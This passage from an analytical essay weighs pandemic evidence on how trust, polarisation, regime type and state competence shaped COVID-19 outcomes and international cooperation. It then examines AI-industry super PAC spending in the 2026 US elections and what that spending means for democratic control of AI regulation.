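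One explanation is that the ratings count laboratories and plans but don't measure how well leaders use them. Another is that better-prepared countries look worse in comparisons because they record a larger share of their infections and deaths. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that better-prepared countries did have more complete records. The 177-country study corrected for undercounting, but its corrections are estimates.

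### Political division and deaths in the United States

A country's average level of trust can hide polarisation, the division of its people into opposing camps that distrust each other. Suppose each infected person would infect three others if nobody were immune, and a vaccine blocks infection completely. If 70% of people in every area take it, each case leads to 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 new cases, and the outbreak shrinks.

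Now suppose 90% take it in one half of the country and 50% in the other. The average is still 70%, but if the two halves rarely mix, each case in the less vaccinated half leads to 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 new cases, and the outbreak there grows. The real vaccines blocked infection less well than the one in this example, but they greatly reduced deaths, so a divided response could still be deadly.

Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, looked for such a divide in Ohio and Florida. They matched 538,159 deaths between 2018 and 2021 with voter records from 2017. They identified each person's party by registration in Florida and by recent primary voting in Ohio. They then used deaths in 2018 and 2019 to predict how many people of each party, age group and county would normally die each week, and counted deaths above that number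 as excess deaths.

| Period | Excess deaths, Republicans | Excess deaths, Democrats | Gap, adjusted for age and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 to March 2021 | 19.4% | 18.8% | −0.9 points |
| April to December 2021 | 25.8% | 18.1% | 7.7 points |

All adults in both states could get a vaccine from April 2021. The small gap between the Republican and Democratic rates before then could be due to chance. Afterwards the Republican rate was 43% higher, and the gap was larger in counties where fewer people got vaccinated.

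This makes vaccine refusal a likely cause, but Wallace and colleagues did not know who had been vaccinated or what people died of. Party affiliation might also reflect differences in health, income or insurance. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* reports that Americans' political views became a better predictor of their health during the 2010s, before the pandemic. An explanation based on such differences would still have to account for why the gap opened only in 2021.

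The gap appeared mainly in Ohio, and in Florida it was too small to distinguish from chance. Among people aged 65 to 74, Democrats had a higher excess death rate than Republicans.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. An earlier version of the research, *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, put the later gap at 10.4 points, or 153% of the Democratic rate. That implies an excess death rate of about 7% among Democrats, compared with 18% in the published paper. Both versions found a gap in the same direction, but the 43% figure is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

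Death rates may have diverged by party before vaccines arrived. *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability* found that between October 2020 and February 2021, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had up to three times the death rate of Democratic-leaning ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict what Wallace and colleagues found in Ohio and Florida, because they compared voters within the same state, where loose rules endanger supporters of both parties. County figures also cannot show which residents died.

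Lima, Costa and colleagues (2024), in *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality*, found a similar pattern in Brazil. Municipalities that gave more of their votes to Jair Bolsonaro, who played down the virus as president, had higher peaks of excess deaths. Some of the harm may therefore come from what leaders tell their supporters rather than from division itself, since two parties that hate each other could still both recommend a vaccine.

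### Did democracies do better than autocracies?

Early in the pandemic, some researchers thought autocracies had an advantage because they could lock down cities without a debate. Official death rates were lower in autocracies than in democracies. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that by September 2021 there had been about one infection per 1,000 people in China, compared with 433 per 1,000 worldwide.

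But governments can manipulate official death counts. *Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?* (Neumayer and Plümper, 2022) compared COVID-19 deaths with excess deaths in 93 countries that published their total number of deaths. Officials can easily undercount COVID-19 deaths by defining them narrowly, but hiding that someone has died is harder. After adjusting for age, income, vaccination and other factors, the study found the autocratic advantage only in the official COVID-19 figures.

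Neumayer and Plümper estimate that the most autocratic countries missed 12.7 more deaths per 100,000 people each month than the most democratic ones. In a country of 50 million, that would be 6,350 more missed deaths a month. The method cannot prove that a particular government lied, because deaths also go uncounted when doctors lack tests. Neumayer and Plümper make an exception for Belarus, whose figures they consider plainly fabricated because it never reported more than 11 deaths in a day before mid-August 2021. Annaka, in *Political regime, data transparency, and COVID-19 death cases*, also concludes that greater openness about data probably explains why democracies reported more deaths.

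Hiding deaths can weaken the response to a pandemic, because people take fewer precautions when they think the danger is small. Concealment can also delay the first warning. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new disease.

There is less evidence that democracies saved more lives. Among the 93 countries, more democratic ones had fewer excess deaths, but the result was only marginally significant. It was no longer significant when Neumayer and Plümper added 65 countries for which WHO had to estimate some or all of the totals. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* found a more robust link between democracy and fewer excess deaths, but Bollyky and colleagues found no significant link between electoral democracy and either infections or the death rate among infected people.

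A few famous cases cannot settle the question. China kept infections very low for two years, but so did New Zealand, a democracy. These studies also end too early to cover China's whole response. In December 2022 China abruptly ended its strict controls, and the virus spread through the country within weeks.

### Four things that "weaker democracy" can mean

The pandemic evidence differs for regime type, trust, polarisation and state competence. People who argue that democratic harm raises catastrophic risk often treat these as one thing.

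| Factor | Main finding | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **Regime type** | Democracies counted deaths more honestly and may have had fewer | The link with excess deaths changes with the sample |
| **Trust** | Countries with more trust had fewer infections | Success may have created some of the trust |
| **Polarisation** | Republicans had more excess deaths than Democrats once vaccines were available | The gap was mainly in one state |
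| **State competence** | Countries with more effective governments had fewer excess deaths | Infections showed no such link, and preparedness ratings predicted nothing |

The finding on competence comes from Neumayer and Plümper, who used the World Bank's ratings of public services and civil servants. The effect was independent of regime type, so an autocracy with good administrators could do better than a democracy with bad ones. Bollyky and colleagues found no significant link using the same kind of rating. However, they tested each indicator separately and set a strict threshold for significance because there were so many, which means they could have missed a modest effect.

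Findings on populist governments are similarly mixed. The study of democratic quality cites research on 42 countries, which found that excess mortality was 8 percentage points higher under populist governments, but Bollyky and colleagues found no significant link between populism and infections.

These factors can also have opposing effects within one country. The United States is one of the most polarised democracies in the world, yet its companies helped to develop effective vaccines in less than a year. Polarisation probably reduced the number of people who took them, though. In an AI emergency, polarisation might likewise do little harm to engineers' search for a fix but much more to any measure that needs millions of people to cooperate.

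The pandemic therefore gives moderate support to the premise about response capacity if democratic harm means lower trust or deeper division, but much less if it means less competitive elections.

### Why countries failed to cooperate

Rich countries bought most of the early vaccines. Canada ordered enough to vaccinate its population several times over. India, a major supplier to poorer countries, held back exports in 2021 when its own infections surged. Bollyky and colleagues left poorer countries out of their analysis of vaccination because many lacked supplies.

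Polarisation does little to explain why governments put their own people first. Governments that their citizens trusted did so too, and leaders who answer to voters have a strong reason to. A healthy democracy can protect its citizens well while sharing poorly with other countries.

Polarisation better explains the US withdrawal from WHO. Trump began withdrawing in 2020, Biden reversed this on his first day in office, and Trump ordered withdrawal again on his first day back in 2025. American officials complain that WHO ignored an early warning from Taiwan, but Biden knew of the same complaints and chose to stay.

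The US withdrawal from WHO took effect in January 2026. *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026) reports that WHO cut its budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and lost about a quarter of its 9,401 staff. Any AI agency that depended on American money would risk losing it after each presidential election.

China has no competing parties, so party conflict cannot explain its caution about funding WHO. It promised WHO an extra $500 million over five years, but 林 reports that 17 months later there was no record of a payment. The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) reports that China now owes the largest compulsory contribution of any member, but that its voluntary donations remained low in 2025.

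WHO's members adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but they put off the hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the products made from them. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex, according to WHO (2026). Nine rounds of talks since July 2025 have not settled it. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that negotiators made considerable progress in November and aim to finish by May 2027.

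The dispute is over what countries and vaccine companies should give each other, and when. A country that discovers a dangerous virus can send samples and genetic data abroad, where companies use them to make vaccines, but it then has to hope that the companies will sell it some. Indonesia, speaking for a group of mostly developing countries, said that no country wants its response to depend on "charity", according to *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026).

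The African countries therefore want pathogen data to stay under the control of the countries or regions that provide it. Manufacturers would have to sign a contract to share the benefits before they got access. The European Union prefers to build on existing laboratories and databases, with more flexible rules. The EU and other industrialised countries fear that strict contracts from the earliest stage of research would slow the work, burden small companies and encourage people to bypass the system (Buder 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*).

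Both positions follow from ordinary national interest. Countries that expect to supply samples want guarantees, while countries with large drug industries want easy access. The talks remained deadlocked after the United States left WHO, so American polarisation cannot be the main obstacle. The absence of the United States may still make a deal less valuable, because many of the likely vaccine makers are American.

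Governments find it much easier to support cooperation when it requires nothing of them. In October 2026, 153 countries voted for a non-binding UN declaration on pandemics and only the United States, Israel and Argentina voted against it, according to The Rio Times' *Argentina Among 3 to Reject UN Pandemic Declaration* (2026).

An AI treaty could stall the way the Pandemic Agreement did. Countries that accept inspections or report dangerous incidents will want chips, models or protection in return, just as countries that share virus samples want vaccines. If negotiators leave those terms to a later annex, they may adopt a treaty that countries cannot sign until they agree on the annex.

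## The 2026 US elections and the power to regulate AI

An AI treaty would need national lawmakers willing to restrict their own companies, and those companies can pay to influence who becomes a lawmaker. This form of harm to democracy can weaken control of AI more directly than a loss of public trust. If AI companies help choose the lawmakers who regulate them, voters may recognise a danger and still not get a law against it. The US elections of November 3, 2026 were the first general elections in which AI companies' owners and staff spent heavily on both sides of the debate over regulating AI.

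### Unlimited money, partly anonymous

Since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, American companies, unions and individuals have been able to spend unlimited amounts on campaign advertising through super PACs (political action committees). A super PAC cannot give money to candidates or plan its advertisements with them. An ordinary company PAC can give to candidates, but the contributions it receives are limited. Anthropic's, for example, can collect at most $5,000 a year from each employee, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

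Super PACs must name their donors, but some non-profits that fund them do not have to, as Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* explains. When a donor gives to a super PAC through one of these non-profits, the public sees only the non-profit's name.

Leading the Future, a political network launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single federal law that would override state AI laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker built on federal filings, shows that the network's main super PAC raised $75.1 million, almost all of it from four people. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. In April, the network had announced a total of more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash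 piles up* (2026). The difference may include pledges and money for its non-profit arm, which does not have to name its donors.

The rival network, Public First, wants binding safety rules. Anthropic (2026) has given $40 million to its non-profit parent, Public First Action, on condition that none of it is used to influence elections. The money can still help campaigns indirectly, by paying for educational work and so freeing other donors' money. By the end of June the non-profit said it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given $20 million by then, and the non-profit doesn't have to disclose who gave the rest.

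That gap matters because the non-profit pays for most of the network's campaigning. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* shows that the non-profit supplied $15.4 million of the $20.7 million the network's Democratic arm had raised by the end of September. Some donors gave openly. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $1 million from Anthropic's Dario Amodei and large sums from members of his staff.

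Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, tried to make the AI industry's support a liability for candidates. Their backers include AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, according to Gage (2026) in *The AI factions*. Gage estimates that industry-aligned super PACs spent $27.9 million, less than the $44.4 million spent by Public First, these two groups and their allies. Citation Needed's figure for Leading the Future alone is $37.6 million, which is still below the opponents' total.

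### How a threat can stop a law

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as building up a huge fund, punishing candidates who favour regulation and rewarding friendly ones in both parties. A lawmaker who fears an $8 million attack may quietly drop a bill even if the money is never spent, and no filing will record that influence.

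The threat depends on a reputation for winning, which a group can inflate by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Such threats work best against the first few lawmakers to act. Suppose a group can afford two large attacks and chooses its targets at random from a bill's sponsors. Each sponsor has a 50% chance of being attacked if there are four sponsors, but only a 2% chance if there are 100. An industry can therefore stop a bill with little support much more cheaply than one that already has broad support.

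### Three contests

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, a safe Democratic seat. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.2 million against candidate Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First's Democratic arm spent $15 million supporting him. An early advertisement attacked laws like his as a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

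Bores, whom the AI industry had helped to oppose, came second. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores might have lost even without the industry's opposition, since his allies outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one. But other lawmakers could still see that writing an AI law might lead the industry to campaign against them.

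In California, Scott Wiener, the author of the state's frontier AI law, ran for Nancy Pelosi's old seat in the House of Representatives. Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch* predicted that Leading the Future would oppose him, because many of its backers despised his work on AI bills. Citation Needed's records show that the network's super PACs spent money against only one candidate, Bores. In October, Public First gave another $3 million to a group supporting Wiener, and he won.

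South Carolina's Senate race was Leading the Future's biggest bet in a competitive general election. Its super PACs spent $5.2 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, about half of it through a new arm created to help candidates who favoured data centres. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline", according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

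### What the advertisements left out

Many of the super PACs' advertisements, on both sides, never mentioned AI. They covered issues more likely to influence voters, such as immigration, Trump and health care. A voter could watch one without learning that its sponsors wanted to shape AI law, and names such as "Think Big" and "Jobs and Democracy" gave little indication of that aim.

Not knowing who paid for an advertisement and what they want damages voters' ability to judge, even if every statement in it is true. Many voters don't know this, although the candidate who benefits does. If the candidate wins, the result doesn't show what voters think of AI regulation, yet the sponsors may expect something in return.

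The groups' spending can also be hard to trace. The Campaign Legal Center, a non-profit that monitors campaign finance, complained that two of Leading the Future's super PACs had each reported paying nearly all their funds to a single, newly created company. Its *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* argues that this hid who was ultimately paid and for what.

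Voters heard about AI from candidates. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). One advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

### What happened in November

Democrats won both houses of Congress. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) explains that from January they will be able to open investigations, pass bills and block the president's nominees.

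Leading the Future did badly. Gage lists three competitive general-election races in which it supported Republicans, and all three candidates lost. Most of its other general-election money went to safe seats. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed ten candidates, all of whom lost, but nine were Republicans in a very bad year for the party.

Party explains these results better than AI policy does. The Democrats Public First supported won, while most of its Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, supported by the AI industry's Leading the Future, beat Republican Scott Singer, supported by Public First on the safety side.

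Poll results on how much AI mattered to voters may depend on the question asked. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes an October poll in which fewer than 0.5% named either as their most important issue. Both results can be accurate, but the October poll is the better guide to what decided votes, because someone may care about AI when a pollster mentions it and still vote on the economy.

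*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI decided few votes outside some local contests, but that members of Congress will now fear the industry's money less. By contrast, The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories partly to their use of voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Lawmakers who believe this second explanation may act on it whether or not it is true.

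### The votes on data centres

The results of local ballot measures were much clearer. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 measures across ten states, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, imposed conditions on data-centre companies that seek tax breaks.

These votes overstate national opposition, since measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. Opponents of data centres also usually complain about utility bills, water use and air pollution rather than catastrophic risk.

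The votes could still slow AI development. Hashim reports a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. But a town that refuses a data centre has no say over the models that companies train elsewhere. The votes are evidence that citizens can overrule a rich industry when they understand the question and it is on the ballot. Rules for testing frontier models are more technical, and no American voted on them directly.

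### Has money captured the law?

The elections suggest that industry money has not yet disabled democratic control of AI. Leading the Future started with a large fund and an apparent advantage, but it could not stop its opponents from raising more. Public opinion and pressure from AI workers also limited its power. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI staff.

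However, much of the money on the safety side came from another part of the AI industry. Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would help its own business. Rival companies can limit each other's influence only while they disagree, and voters would lose that protection if the companies agreed on a law that suited them all.

The industry could also spend far more. By Stan's figures, AI super PACs spent $79 million in total, less than Anthropic's average daily revenue in the first half of 2026 (about $90 million a day, or $16.3 billion over the six months). Leading the Future still had more than $20 million after the election and says it is preparing for 2028.

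The industry also does not need to win elections. Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that it had already got much of what it wanted when Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws threatened states with lawsuits and a loss of funds. Companies can also work through state politics, which has produced most of the binding AI rules in the US. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a Meta-backed PAC spent more than $1.2 million on state-level races in Texas.

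### What would count as evidence in 2027

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no strong federal AI law. Democrats have repeatedly signalled that AI is a top priority. Hashim and colleagues reported that, before the election, Representative Greg Casar said Democrats would call AI chief executives before Congress if they won the House. Hashim predicts that a bill stronger than the proposed FRONTIER Act will pass in the first few months of 2027. The bill would require companies to test the most powerful models and get approval for them, and would override fewer state laws.

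The Democrats' majority may not be enough to pass AI regulation. The morning after the election, Hashim thought they might end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so even if every Democrat voted for a bill, they would need four Republican senators. If Trump vetoed it, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override him. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the party to divide over AI, so unanimous Democratic support is far from certain.

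The failure of a bill would therefore not prove that money had bought the result. Different outcomes would support different conclusions:

| Outcome in 2027 | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A law requires independent testing, lets the government block dangerous models and includes duties that the main donors opposed | Elected lawmakers can still control the industry |
| A law overrides state rules but replaces them with weak or voluntary duties | Capture by companies that oppose regulation |
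| A law looks strict but mostly burdens competitors of the companies that lobbied for it | Capture by companies that support regulation |
| Congress passes a strong law and Trump vetoes it | Little about campaign money, though lobbying of the White House may matter |
| Bills stall in Congress | Unclear without evidence of why |

A weak law could do more lasting harm than a delay. David Primo, a political scientist, told ABC News that a regulatory system is very hard to change once it is entrenched (*The AI industry is all in for the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

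If bills stall, researchers could compare lawmakers who received industry support with colleagues from the same party and similar districts who did not. A difference in their votes would suggest influence, but donors also choose candidates who already agree with them. It would be stronger evidence if lawmakers changed position after a donation or a threat, or if drafts showed that companies had removed a safety requirement.

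The best opportunity to regulate AI may be short. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, places it after the midterms and before the next primaries, which will make lawmakers worry again about who might fund a challenger.
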